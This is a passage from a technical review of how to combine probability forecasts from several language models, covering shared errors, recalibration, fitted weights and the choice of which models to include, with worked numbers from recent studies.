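They also found that models grouped by ability more than by company. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, was closer to Gemini 3.1 Pro than to Claude Sonnet 4.5. This is compatible with the company effect that Kim and colleagues found, because the grouping counts all matching answers, and accurate models often give the same correct answer.

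### How often two models are both wrong

Correlation alone does not determine how often two models share an error. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, consider two models that judge whether claims are true. If they wrongly accept false claims at rates p1 and p2, and r is the correlation between these errors, the share of false claims that both accept is

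p1·p2 + r × √(p1(1 − p1) × p2(1 − p2))

The first term is the overlap that would occur by chance if the errors were independent. The second is the extra overlap from correlation.

A modest gain in accuracy can reduce shared mistakes more than a substantial drop in the correlation between models' errors. Suppose two models each wrongly accept 20% of false claims, and their errors have a correlation of 0.36. They then both accept 9.8% of false claims, compared with 4% if their errors were independent. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces the 9.8% to 8.2%, while keeping it at 0.36 and lowering both error rates to 15% reduces it to 6.8%.

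Gorbett and colleagues found a similar pattern in 15 open-weight models on five datasets. They took each model's verdict from its yes-or-no answer and from probes, simple classifiers trained to detect from a model's internal activity whether a claim is true. With one kind of probe, errors had an average correlation of 0.26 for pairs from different model families and 0.36 for pairs from the same family. But the share of false claims that both models accepted was only slightly lower for cross-family pairs, at 8.9% against 9.8%. With another kind of probe, that share was slightly higher for cross-family pairs, at 8.9% against 8.4%, partly because they included some weaker models.

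Two models' error rates and the correlation between their errors determine exactly how often both are wrong, but calculating those figures requires an answer key. Gorbett and colleagues get a partial measure without one by asking models about each claim and its opposite. If two models both accept both statements, they must share an error. But if both accept the false statement and reject the true one, their answers look the same as those of two models that are right. After a correction for the models' tendency to answer yes, the check detected between 30% and 78% of the shared errors in their text answers. Agreement among forecasts has the same limitation, since a small spread could mean that the models are all right or all wrong.

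### When every model is wrong

With three or more models, the error rates and all the pairwise correlations don't fully describe how the models' errors overlap. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) proves this with an example of three models, A, B and C. In the version below, each row covers a quarter of the questions.

| Questions | Wrong models in case 1 | Wrong models in case 2 |
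|---|---|---|
| First quarter | None | A, B and C |
| Second quarter | A and B | A |
| Third quarter | A and C | B |
| Last quarter | B and C | C |

In both cases, each model is wrong half the time and every pairwise correlation is zero. In case 1, at least one model is right on every question, while in case 2 all three are wrong on a quarter of the questions. Yet a majority vote is right only 25% of the time in case 1 and 75% of the time in case 2.

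If the questions are yes-or-no, the simple average of the votes has a Brier score of 1/3 in both cases. The squared error of any weighted average depends only on the models' average errors, variances and pairwise correlations. The missing information therefore matters for voting and routers, which send each question to one model, but not for the Brier score of an average.

If β is the share of questions that every model gets wrong, no router or vote can be right on more than 1 − β of the questions. This ceiling is the strictest of He and colleagues' baselines, applied to a panel of different models. The largest possible gain over the best model is that model's error rate minus β.

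Chen tested 67 models on 330 competition mathematics problems. All of them failed on 17, so β, the share of problems that every model fails, was 5.2%. The best model scored 83.6%, so a router or vote could gain at most 11.2 percentage points. Predicting β from the pairwise correlations gave only 2.1% to 2.3%. The prediction used a standard statistical model that links the language models' errors through a common factor with a bell-shaped distribution. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu, 2026) used the same kind of statistical model to calculate the lowest error rate a majority vote can reach.

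The gap was absent for pairs and grew to about 2.5 times for the full panel. Chen attributes this to questions that every model gets wrong, which have little effect on pairwise correlations but account for most joint failures in a large group. The estimate is uncertain, with a 90% interval of 1.7 to 3.4, because it depends on only 17 problems. Part of the gap could also come from a few problems with wrong answer keys, which would make every model appear to fail. Chen found the same pattern in programming, where 18 models all failed on 5 of 63 problems.

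Multiple-choice questions can overstate the highest accuracy that aggregation could reach. On a set of 130 graduate-level science questions, at least one of 52 models answered each question correctly. When Chen removed the answer options and tested 18 models, all of them failed on 10 of the 79 questions with complete results. Chen tested fewer models, but lucky guesses on the multiple-choice version probably explain much of the difference.

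On a mixed set of questions, a perfect router choosing among 15 models for each question would have beaten the best single model by 4.4 percentage points. The best of four practical routers achieved only about 9% of that gain, with an uncertainty range that included zero. Majority votes among three models scored on average 2 points lower than their best member on this set and 10 points lower on a harder one.

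The ceiling does not apply to a debate or a supervising model that can produce a new answer, or to an average of probabilities, which may match no model's forecast. But an average with nonnegative weights always lies between the lowest and highest forecasts, so if every model gives less than a 50% chance to an event that then happens, the average does too.

### What shared errors leave for weights to fix

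Write each model's error on a question as s + u, where s is the part that all the models share and u is the model's own part. If the weights sum to one, the combined error is

s + (weighted average of the u's)

Whatever the weights, s remains. Fortuna and Bertalanič show that the median and trimmed mean leave it unchanged too.

Weights can reduce only the models' own errors. When skill and correlations are equal across the panel, the error variance is

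v × (r + (1 − r) × sum of squared weights)

Equal weights are optimal in this case by Elliott's condition, and they minimize the sum of squared weights. When the correlation is high, other weights increase the error variance less. If one of ten such models gets half the weight and the other nine split the rest equally, the error variance is 23% higher than with equal weights when the correlation is 0.4, and 7% higher when it is 0.7.

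Fitted weights can help only when models differ in skill or when some pairs have more correlated errors than others. Differences in skill matter more when the correlation is high. With two unbiased forecasts whose errors have correlation r, the weaker one should get no weight once its typical error reaches 1/r times the better one's. That threshold is 1.25 times at a correlation of 0.8 and 2.5 times at 0.4. The models in the Colombian panel differed widely in skill, so weights might have helped there. The World Cup panel had much less scope for this, since none of the 21 differences between pairs of models was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

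Nearly identical models can also justify unequal weights, but company names do not always reveal them. Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between a Google model and one from the company Writer, but found that the two chose the same wrong option on 99.9% of the questions both got wrong. A user can also choose less correlated models. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026), by Aitchison and colleagues, reports that panels chosen for diversity gave fewer wrong majority answers than equally capable panels on all ten benchmarks. The largest reduction was 4.3 per 100 questions, but on that benchmark the diverse panels also left more questions unanswered and gave slightly fewer right answers.

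Recalibration can remove a shared error that follows the same pattern across questions, such as the forecasters' tilt toward "yes". On the Fermi problems, averaging thirty answers reduced error by 1.5% relative to a single answer, and by 4.3% with a correction fitted on other questions. The correction left the part of the shared error specific to each question almost unchanged. Reducing that part requires better models or new information, such as the results of web searches, which helped the World Cup forecasts more than averaging did.

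## Fitted weights tested on stored model forecasts

To test fitted weights, a researcher can reuse stored forecasts on questions with known outcomes, which gives every rule the same inputs and requires no new model answers. The researcher fits a rule on some of the questions, freezes it, and scores it on the others alongside the simple average. Douven used this design in 2026, as did Peng and colleagues, and in both studies the best fitted rules clearly beat the simple average. But besides counting some models more than others, a fitted rule can recalibrate forecasts that are too high, too low or too confident, and a user could recalibrate the simple average just as well.

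### Recalibration and extremizing

Suppose a forecaster gives the same probability q to many events, and a share f of them happen. The average Brier score on these events is

f(1 − f) + (q − f)²

Only the second term depends on the forecast, and replacing q with f removes it. If a forecaster assigns 60% to events that happen 40% of the time, the score is 0.24 + 0.04 = 0.28. Recalibrating the forecasts to 40% lowers the score to 0.24, but it doesn't help distinguish the events that will happen from those that won't.

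An average of forecasts can need recalibration even when the individual forecasts do not. *Combining probability forecasts* (Ranjan and Gneiting, 2010) showed this before Krüger's proof did. For example, two forecasters might each run an independent test for an event that has a 50% chance of happening. If each test is right 80% of the time, each forecaster gives either 80% or 20%. When both give 80%, their average is also 80%, but the event happens 94.1% of the time (0.8² divided by 0.8² + 0.2²). Replacing an average of 80% with 94.1%, and 20% with 5.9%, keeps the two forecasts equally weighted and lowers the expected Brier score from 0.131 to 0.118.

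A formula with one parameter, a, can make this correction. If m is the average and q the corrected forecast, then

ln(q/(1 − q)) = a × ln(m/(1 − m))

Values of a above 1 push the forecast away from 50%, values below 1 pull it toward 50%, and a = 1 leaves it unchanged. With a = 2, an average of 0.8 becomes 0.941. The five forecasts in the first section averaged 0.714, which becomes 0.862 with a = 2 and 0.612 with a = 0.5.

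*Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* (Baron, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) explains why averages of human forecasts tend to be too moderate. One reason is that random errors near 0 or 1 can move a forecast further toward the middle than toward the extreme. If the evidence supports 95% and two forecasters err by 1.5 in opposite directions on the log-odds scale, they forecast 98.8% and 80.9%, which average only 90%. The median of many such forecasts avoids this problem, and the log-odds mean arguably does too. The other reason affects all three averages. Forecasters moderate their forecasts because they know they have seen only part of the evidence. When people with different evidence lean the same way, the group should be more confident than its typical member.

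Satopää, Baron and colleagues (2014), in *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model*, developed a one-parameter rule that extremizes the average log-odds. It beat several widely used methods on more than 1,300 experts' forecasts of 69 geopolitical events. They regard the rule as robust against overfitting because it has only one parameter. *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that the analyst can still choose that parameter freely. The parameter therefore needs testing on held-out questions, like any fitted weight.

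Language models may need less extremizing than people, or the opposite correction. They share many of their errors, which suggests that they also share much of their evidence. If the two forecasters above had both read the result of the same test, 80% would be the right answer, and extremizing with a = 2 would worsen the expected Brier score from 0.160 to 0.180. An overconfident model needs a value of a below 1, which moves its forecasts toward 50%.

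The one-parameter formula also treats 50% as neutral, which is wrong for rare events. In a city where it rains one day in ten, a forecaster who says 20% has some evidence for rain. If two forecasters say 20% on independent evidence, the combined probability is 36%, but the formula with a = 2 gives 6%. Platt scaling, a common two-parameter correction, adds a constant b to the right-hand side. In this example, b = 2.2 gives the correct 36%. A negative b lowers every forecast, which can correct a bias toward "yes".

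A fitted rule usually mixes weighting with recalibration. If a regression assigns coefficients of 0.9 and 0.3 to two models' log-odds, the result is the same as averaging the log-odds with weights of 75% and 25% and then extremizing with a = 1.2. Either step could explain why the rule beats the simple average.

### Fifteen models and 94 new questions

Douven took questions from Manifold Markets, a website where people bet play money on future events. The 15 models ranged from Mistral 7B, which can run on a local computer, to Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. They could not search the web and could reason only briefly. Of the 94 test questions, 44 resolved to yes and 50 to no.

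Douven fitted two rules on the 160 earlier questions. The first, a logistic regression, multiplies each model's probability by a coefficient, adds the results and converts the total to a probability. The second, a neural network with about 3,100 parameters, could also respond to particular combinations of forecasts. Douven also tested a formula that uses only two of the models.

| Rule | Brier score on the 94 questions | Difference from always saying 50% |
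|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.343 | 0.093 worse |
| Simple average | 0.313 | 0.063 worse |
| Neural network | 0.264 | 0.014 worse |
| Always saying 50% | 0.250 | none |
| Two-model formula | 0.243 | 0.007 better |
| Logistic regression | 0.241 | 0.009 better |

The logistic regression's Brier score was 0.072, or 23%, lower than the simple average's. Always forecasting 50% would have given a score 0.063 lower than the simple average's. The neural network and all 15 individual models did worse than this constant forecast.

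The simple average did badly because its forecasts were far from 50% but uninformative. Douven used the AUC to measure how well each rule ranked the statements. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen true statement gets a higher forecast than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5, and the simple average had 0.498. If its forecasts had no relation to the outcomes, moving each one halfway to 50% would have lowered its Brier score to about 0.266, nearly as good as the neural network's 0.264.

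The same overconfidence affected the fixed rules. For the ten models that Douven reached through company servers, the simple average scored 0.312 on the test questions, the median 0.343 and the log-odds mean 0.360. The log-odds mean did worst because confident forecasts were often wrong on these questions.

The significance tests also fit this reading. The logistic regression beat the simple average on only 46 of the 94 questions, but its wins were large and its losses small. Its advantage was therefore significant in a permutation test, which compares mean scores (p = 0.002), but not in a sign test, which counts wins (p = 0.84). A rule that only pulled the average partway toward 50% would show the same pattern, and it would also win on 46 questions, those where the average was on the wrong side of 50%. The neural network won more often, on 62 questions. The tests for both fitted rules compare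 them with the simple average, not with a constant forecast of 50%.

### Uncorrelated errors or less confidence

Douven instead argues that the fitted rules do well because they exploit models whose errors are unlike those of the rest. In the logistic regression, the absolute size of a model's coefficient had a correlation of 0.482 with how independent its errors were of the other models' errors, but almost no correlation with its accuracy (−0.075). If the rules had merely identified the best models, the most accurate ones should have had the largest coefficients.

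Nine of the 15 coefficients were negative, so a higher forecast from any of those nine models lowered the combined forecast. A model with a negative weight can still be useful if its errors follow a consistent and distinctive pattern. All five small models that Douven ran locally had an AUC below 0.5 on the 208 questions of the main dataset, meaning they tended to rank false statements above true ones. Aitchison and colleagues also found that weaker models can improve a group if their forecasts differ enough from the others'.

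To see what the neural network had learned, Douven used symbolic regression, a search for short formulas that reproduce a network's output. In all 50 runs, the search used eight models, including four of the best and three of the worst. The simplest useful formula applied the logistic function, 1/(1 + e^−x), to Gemini Pro's probability minus Claude Haiku's.

This formula can produce only forecasts between about 27% and 73%, because the difference between two probabilities lies between −1 and 1. If Gemini Pro's forecast is 90% and Claude Haiku's is 60%, the formula gives 57%. If both forecasts are 95%, it gives 50%. Its score of 0.243 is close to the logistic regression's 0.241, which Douven takes as a sign that a few models with complementary errors provide most of the benefit. But it is also close to 0.25, the score of a formula that always gives 50%. The test questions were also not all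 new, because Douven derived the formula from a network trained on the main dataset, which contains 48 of the 94.

The two explanations overlap, because subtracting one model from another removes whatever they have in common. Weights that sum to one cannot reduce an error that all models share, as the previous section showed. Douven's logistic regression and the two-model formula are free of this restriction, and the formula's coefficients of 1 and −1 sum to zero. On these questions, the part the forecasts shared was confident and useless, so removing it helped. Shrinking the simple average toward 50% could achieve much of the same effect.

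Recalibration cannot explain all of the improvement, though. A correction that keeps forecasts in the same order leaves the AUC unchanged, but the fitted rules raised it from 0.498 to 0.633 for the logistic regression and 0.657 for the neural network. This increase is the best evidence for Douven's account, because the rules must have used some information about which statements were true that the simple average had lost.

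With only 94 questions, each AUC has a margin of error of about 0.11 either way, so both rules probably beat guessing, but perhaps not by much. The logistic regression was on the right side of 50% for 54 questions and the neural network for 57, while always answering "no" would have been right on 50. The correlation of 0.482 comes from only 15 models, and chance would produce one at least that large about 7% of the time. Coefficients with mixed signs are also common when a regression has many similar inputs and little data, and 160 questions are few for fitting 15 coefficients.

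The models may also have seen the answers to many of the 160 fitting questions during training. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, was right on 70% of the questions that resolved before its training cutoff and 44% of the later ones. Douven argues that this handicaps the fitted rules, because their coefficients were fitted on questions whose answers some models had seen and then applied to questions whose answers none had seen. That makes their success on the test questions more impressive, but it leaves open whether fitting on clean questions, whose answers no model had seen, would produce the same coefficients. Douven recommends using at least 200 to 300 clean questions in future work.

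### Pairs of weaker models on ForecastBench

Peng and colleagues used far more questions and avoided the memory problem by using data from ForecastBench, which stores each model's forecast before the outcome occurs. Their data covered 30 forecasting rounds between July 2024 and June 2026. They sorted 70 forecasters into 16 overlapping groups of 7 to 18 members, each with at least 1,000 questions that every member had answered. Each yes-or-no item counts as one question here, including each linked part of a longer question.

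In every group, they identified the model with the best Brier score and tested whether two weaker models combined could match it. This gave 1,121 pairs. They fitted two coefficients for each pair on half of the questions and scored the result on the other half. The fitted linear rule multiplies each probability by its coefficient, adds the two products, and caps the total at 1. The fitted log-odds rule does the same with log-odds, without a cap.

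| Rule | Pairs that matched or beat the group's best model | Pairs that matched or beat both members |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted linear rule | 28.1% | 95.7% |
| Fitted log-odds rule | 7.5% | 91.2% |
| Simple average | 6.2% | 65.7% |
| Log-odds mean | 4.6% | 61.5% |

In a direct comparison on the same pairs, the fitted linear rule also scored better than the simple average for 949 of 1,121 (85%), and the fitted log-odds rule scored better than the log-odds mean for 77%. Each fit used at least 500 questions to estimate two numbers, so lack of data was not much of an obstacle. The combination puzzle in economic forecasting arose with far shorter records.

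Peng and colleagues emphasize that with the fitted linear rule, at least one pair matched the best model in 11 of the 16 groups, compared with 8 for the simple average. These counts are generous because each group's best pair was chosen from 15 to 136 pairs by its score on the test questions. But each group's best model was chosen the same way, which makes it harder to beat. The 28.1% figure avoids the problem of selecting the best pair because it counts every pair. However, the pairs share many models and questions, so the figure is far less certain than if it came from 1,121 independent tests.

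The random split of the questions also helps the fitted rules, because it separates some linked parts and draws both halves from the same dates. If models overestimated probabilities by a certain amount in one half, they almost certainly did so in the other. Someone who fits a rule today and uses it next year can't be sure the models' errors will stay the same.

### Coefficients that sum to less than one

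The coefficients in Peng and colleagues' rules cannot be negative, but they need not sum to 1. If they sum to S, the linear rule amounts to multiplying a weighted average by S. When S is below 1, this moves every forecast toward "no".

One of the most successful pairs combined Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Mistral Large, with coefficients of 0.4535 and 0.2284. This is equivalent to weighting the two models 67% and 33%, then multiplying the result by 0.68. If both models forecast 60%, the rule gives 41%, whereas any weighted average would give 60%. The rule can never give a forecast above 68%. The pair's Brier score was 0.152, well below the 0.180 of Claude 3 Opus, the best single model in the group.

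Scaling of this kind was common among the successful pairs. Peng and colleagues list the coefficients of the best linear pair in each group. In nine groups the coefficients summed to between 0.66 and 0.80, and in eight of those the pair matched the group's best model. In the other seven groups the sum was between 0.99 and 1.06, and only three pairs matched the best model. When they repeated the analysis on groups with at least 4,000 shared questions, 67% of linear pairs matched the best model, compared with 12% for the simple average. The best pair's coefficients summed to between 0.66 and 0.80 in each of those groups.

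Forecasts from newer models may need less scaling. The seven groups whose weights sum to nearly one contain only models released in 2025 or later, while each of the other nine includes at least one older model. But newer models also answered later questions, so the difference could come from the questions.

One likely reason for the downward scaling is how ForecastBench combines questions. A question about rain in two cities can have four linked parts: rain in both, in only the first, in only the second, or in neither. Exactly one of these happens, so if a model's four probabilities add up to more than 100%, scaling them down will usually help. On such questions, 50% is also a poor baseline, because always saying 25% would score 0.1875.

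The fitted log-odds rule can weight the models as unequally as the linear rule can, but it has no constant, so it can only move forecasts toward or away from 50%. When both models forecast 60%, for example, it cannot give less than 50%. In the group that includes Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Mistral Large, the linear rule scored better than the log-odds rule for all 28 pairs, by 0.018 to 0.038. The linear rule matched the group's best model with 27 pairs, and the log-odds rule did so with 2. If unequal weights were the main source of the gain, the two rules' scores should have been much closer.

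Results by subject show the same pattern. On finance questions, the coefficients of the best linear pairs summed to between 0.54 and 0.82, and 82% of all pairs matched their group's best model. On politics questions, the sums were between 0.81 and 1.00, and 22% of pairs matched their group's best model. Peng and colleagues suggest that pairs could succeed more easily on finance because the best single models were weak there, with Brier scores between 0.210 and 0.247. For the subject analyses, they kept the linked parts of a question in the same half, so leakage between parts cannot explain the finance result.

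In one finance group, the best pair had coefficients of 0.5378 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and zero for the other model, so the rule only multiplied Claude's forecasts by 0.54. It scored 0.201, while the best unscaled model in the group scored 0.247. The best log-odds pair in that group scored 0.246. Its coefficients were only 0.18 and 0.11, which leave most forecasts close to 50%.

Peng and colleagues also measured calibration directly by sorting forecasts into ten bins and comparing the average forecast in each bin with the share of events that happened. The fitted linear rule matched or beat the best model on this measure for 69% of pairs, compared with 24% for the simple average. The fitted rule succeeded much more often on calibration than on the Brier score, which also rewards telling likely events from unlikely ones.

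### The test of recalibration alone

Peng and colleagues tested whether recalibration could explain their results. They applied Platt scaling to each weaker model separately, fitting a and b on the same half of the questions, and then took the recalibrated model with the best test score in each group. This model matched the group's best unscaled model in 7 of the 16 groups, while the best simple average of two models did so in 8. It matched the best fitted pair in only 2. They conclude that combining models improves accuracy beyond what recalibration achieves.

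The conclusion is reasonable, but it concerns the value of adding a second model, not of weighting the models unequally. The fitted linear rule both averages and recalibrates, while a recalibrated single model and the plain simple average each do only one of these. The fitted rule could therefore beat both even if its weights were no better than equal ones.

The comparison also favors the pairs in two smaller ways. There were 1,121 pairs to choose from but only 190 weaker models, counting a model once for each group it was in, so the best pair had more chances to score well by luck. Peng and colleagues also fitted the pairs by Brier score, the same measure they used to judge both methods, but fitted the recalibration by log loss.

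### The missing baseline

Neither Douven nor Peng and colleagues tested a simple average with the same recalibration as the fitted rule. This test would need no new forecasts. A researcher would average the models' forecasts with equal weights, fit the recalibration parameters a and b on the questions used to fit the weights, and score the result on the same test questions. The difference in score between the plain and recalibrated averages would measure the value of recalibration, and the difference between the recalibrated average and the fitted rule would measure the value of unequal weights. The recalibrated average would also be less prone to estimation error, since it has two parameters whether it combines 2 models or 15.

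The simple average ranked Douven's test questions no better than chance, so no recalibration that kept their order could have scored much below 0.25. The logistic regression's weights could therefore have improved on a well-recalibrated average by at most about 0.01. A recalibration fitted on the 160 earlier questions would probably have scored worse than 0.25, because some models had memorized answers to those questions, which would have made the average look more reliable than it was. The logistic regression's lead would then have been larger, but part of it would have come from the contaminated fitting questions.

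For Peng and colleagues' pairs, the published coefficients allow an estimate. Replacing a pair's two coefficients, w1 and w2, with their average keeps the scaling but weights the models equally. Since the fitted coefficients minimize the Brier score on the fitting questions, the change raises that score by

(w1 − w2)²/4 × mean of (p1 − p2)²

where p1 and p2 are the two models' forecasts. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Mistral Large, the first factor is 0.0127. Even if their forecasts typically differed by 30 percentage points, equal weights would cost only 0.0011. The pair's lead over the group's best model was 0.027. With the same assumed gap, the cost is below 0.002 for 13 of the 16 best linear pairs, so a simple average multiplied by one fitted number would probably have done almost as well.

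Unequal weights matter more when the two models differ greatly in skill. They make the largest difference, about 0.015, for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the much smaller GPT-5 Nano, whose coefficients are 0.93 and 0.13. That pair still did worse than the best model in its group. But the models in the best pairs may be closer in skill than those in most pairs, so the weights could account for more of the improvement among the other 1,105 pairs.

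## Choosing which models to average

The crudest way to weight models unequally is to leave some out and give the rest equal weight. The user then has no weights to estimate, but still has to work out which group of models is best. Fifteen models can form 32,767 groups, and some will look good by luck.

### Why the most accurate models may not form the best group

Suppose models A, B and C have Brier scores of 0.15, 0.16 and 0.18. The root-mean-square difference between A's and B's forecasts is 10 percentage points, and C's forecasts differ from each of theirs by 30 on the same measure. By Krogh and Vedelsby's identity, the Brier score of an average is its members' mean score minus the variance among their forecasts, averaged over questions.

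| Group | Members' mean score | Spread | Score of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | 0.1500 | 0 | 0.1500 |
| A and B | 0.1550 | 0.0025 | 0.1525 |
| A and C | 0.1650 | 0.0225 | 0.1425 |
| B and C | 0.1700 | 0.0225 | 0.1475 |
| A, B and C | 0.1633 | 0.0211 | 0.1422 |

A and B are the two most accurate models, but they form the worst pair and score worse than A alone. Replacing B with C, the least accurate model, gives the best pair. Adding B to A and C improves the score by only 0.0003.

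The identity also gives a test for adding one more model to an equally weighted group of n. The new model improves the group's Brier score if

new model's score − group's score < n/(n + 1) × mean squared gap between their forecasts

B's score is 0.0175 worse than that of A and C's average, and the right-hand side is 0.0183, so B barely qualifies.

Correlated errors make the choice difficult. For true-or-false questions, Turkmen and colleagues prove in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* that if errors are independent and the user combines the models' answers optimally, the best group of k models is the k most accurate.

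### A distinctive model that is hard to replace

Aitchison and colleagues looked for the best combination of five forecasts on 113 yes-or-no questions from a Metaculus tournament for forecasting bots. The questions resolved between May and July 2025. The five models were Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4, Kimi K2.5 and a version of OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b with extra training on other forecasting questions. A combination could include at most three forecasts from any one model, which left 101 possibilities. The score was a rescaled log score that gives 0 for always forecasting 50% and 100 for perfect foresight.

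The best team had two forecasts from the specially trained model, one each from Gemini, GPT-5 and Grok 4, and none from Kimi. The best team without Grok scored about 1.7 points worse, although Grok ranked only third on its own. The best team without the specially trained model scored about 0.6 points worse, and the best teams without GPT-5 or without Gemini scored less than 0.1 points worse. GPT-5 and Gemini made such similar forecasts that either could largely replace the other.

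This result is weak evidence, because Aitchison and colleagues chose the best team and scored it on the same questions, and they give no confidence intervals. If all 101 teams were equally good and their scores independent, the top scorer would still beat the teams' average score by about 2.5 standard errors by chance. The teams overlap heavily, so the real bias is smaller, but not zero.

Grok's contribution could also depend on very few questions. An average lead of 1.7 points over 113 questions totals about 192 points. Suppose Grok forecasts a 50% chance of an event, the other models forecast 5%, and the event happens. Including Grok as one of the five models raises the team's forecast from 5% to 14%, which adds 149 points on that question alone.

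The scoring also slightly favored mixed teams. Aitchison and colleagues represented each model by the average of three runs, however many places it had in the team. Giving a model a second place therefore increased its weight without reducing its random error, whereas a real second run would have reduced that error. They also don't report a score for the equal average of all five models, so the gain from selection over the simple average is unknown. All four authors work at Mantic, a forecasting company.

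### Selecting models by the information they add

Turkmen and colleagues tested selection on separate questions. Their method uses mutual information, which measures how much a set of answers reduces uncertainty about the correct one. The method starts with the most informative model, then repeatedly adds the model that contributes the most new information. It is greedy, meaning that it chooses the best next model each time without checking every possible group.

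The researchers turned questions from MedMCQA, a set of medical exam questions, and MMLU, a general knowledge test, into true-or-false statements. They used 80% of the statements to choose models and the other 20% to measure error. They mostly combined the models' answers with a lookup rule. For each pattern of answers, such as "true, true, false", the rule gives the label that was more common for that pattern in the 80% used to choose models.

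| Method | Error on MedMCQA, groups of 5 | Error on MMLU, groups of 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Best single model | 17.1% | 15.1% |
| Most accurate models, majority vote | 17.0% | 14.5% |
| Most accurate models, lookup rule | 17.0% | 14.9% |
| Greedy selection, lookup rule | 16.3% | 14.1% |
| All 12 or 13 models, majority vote | 18.9% | 17.4% |

With the same lookup rule, greedy selection lowered the error by 0.7 percentage points on MedMCQA and 0.8 on MMLU. Compared with a majority vote of the six most accurate models on MMLU, the gain was only 0.4 points. These results slightly overstate the greedy method's advantage because they use the group sizes at which it did best on the test statements. Turkmen and colleagues did not test an equal vote among the greedily selected models, so it is unclear whether good selection would be enough without the lookup rule.

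On MedMCQA, four of the five most accurate models came from OpenAI, but in one typical run the greedy method chose two OpenAI models and one each from Alibaba, Moonshot and Google. A method that rewarded accuracy but penalized any agreement did much worse. Its second choice was Llama 3.1 8B, the least accurate of the 12 models, and a majority vote of its first five choices had an error of 22.0%. On a third task, classifying movie reviews as positive or negative, the models' errors were so similar that selection made almost no difference.

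Turkmen and colleagues also calculated how low the error can go as the number of models grows. In their statistical model, each language model has a hidden score that is partly shared with the others, and it answers wrongly when the score falls below a threshold. If every model has accuracy α and any two hidden scores have correlation ρ, the error of an unlimited number of models is

Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − α)/√ρ)

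where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. The floor falls to zero as ρ approaches zero, and rises to a single model's error rate as ρ approaches 1. The 12 models in the medical test had an average accuracy of 74.6% and an average correlation of 0.55, which gives a floor of about 18.6%. The best single model's error was 17.1%, so no number of average models could match it. The true floor may be higher still, since Chen found that a statistical model of this kind underestimates how often a whole panel fails.

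A user can also select for diversity without an answer key. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou collected 38 models' responses to 100 open-ended prompts and measured how well each pair's responses compressed together, since text that shares more structure compresses better. After adjusting for length and character frequencies, they ranked all 501,942 possible groups of five and took the 200 most diverse. Averaged over ten benchmarks, majority votes by these groups were slightly more accurate than those by equally capable groups, with 11.4 wrong answers per 100 questions instead of 12.7, and 72.4 right answers instead of 71.6.

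### Different models or repeated answers from one

Asking one model several times is another way to form a group. *Wisdom of the Machines* (Talebirad, Parsaee and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches on estimating people's weights, small objects' weights and Amazon product prices from photographs. The study used 100 images of each kind and three models: GPT-4o-mini, Qwen2-VL-72B and Llama 3.2 11B. For the weights, it also asked each model 75 times per image, varying the temperature, a setting that controls how random the answers are.

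The median of the three models' answers at temperature 0, where answers hardly vary, beat 68% of individual guesses on average. Sampling one model repeatedly helped only marginally and cost more. Adding repeated samples to the three-model group made no significant difference. Single models sometimes beat the group on one task, but none was best on every task.

The 68% figure is less impressive than it sounds because the median of three answers is always one of the three and can never be the furthest from the truth, which gives it a built-in advantage over a typical guess. The comparison between different models and repeated samples is more useful, though it covers only three fairly weak models. Better information also helped, as giving the models the product's title cut the group's average price error from 88% to 45%.

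Averaging repeated runs of a model can help more when its answers vary. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026), averaging ten runs of GPT-5.1 with a search tool lowered the Brier score from 0.152 to 0.142. By Krogh and Vedelsby's identity, this gain means that individual runs typically differed from the ten-run average by about 10 percentage points. Differences in search results between runs may explain part of this variation, whereas Talebirad and colleagues' models all saw the same image.

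### When the best model beats the group

The evidence against averaging comes from tasks where one model did very well. Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026), in *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, asked models to predict which of 30 technology projects on the crowdfunding website Kickstarter would raise the most money. The models made their predictions while fundraising was still under way, so they could not have memorized the results. Each model compared every pair of projects twice, once in each order, and its ranking was based on how many comparisons each project won.

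Gemini 2.5 Pro's ranking had a correlation of 0.74 with the true ranking. Csaszar and colleagues combined models by putting their win counts on a common scale and adding them with equal weights. The three best models together reached about 0.69, and larger groups also fell below 0.74. The best pair, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 Mini, reached 0.77, but the gain over Gemini alone was not statistically significant.

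The top three included both GPT-5 and GPT-5 Mini, so two near-copies had two thirds of the weight. That could pull the group's result toward their correlations of about 0.71, but it does not easily explain the lower result of 0.69. With only 30 projects, differences this small could be due to chance. The average also lacks its usual guarantee here, because converting the combined scores back into ranks discards information, as rounding does in a majority vote.

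Csaszar and colleagues identified Gemini as the best model only after seeing the outcomes. On a second set of 26 projects, GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting scored 0.69 and Gemini 0.63. The correlation between the models' accuracy rankings on the two sets was only 0.54. A user who picked Gemini based on the first set would have had a good model for the second, but not the best one. Repeated runs were not a reliable substitute for a stronger model. Ten runs improved three of the four models tested but made the fourth much worse, with no gain on average.

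*Wavering Oracles* (2026) reports a larger gap: the most common answer among seven models was right 88.6% of the time, while the best single model was right 95.3% of the time. Ties counted as errors, but even on questions without a tie, the group was right only 91.1% of the time. A lead this large is harder to attribute to luck in picking the best model.

### How many models to use, and how to average them

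Small groups of models seem to provide most of the benefit. Turkmen and colleagues' greedy method did best with four or five of the 12 models on MedMCQA and six of the 13 on MMLU. Because models' errors are correlated, each additional model soon adds little independent information. Peng and colleagues found little improvement beyond two or three weaker models, even with fitted coefficients. Three to five capable models from different companies are therefore a reasonable starting point, although the best number depends on how similar their errors are.

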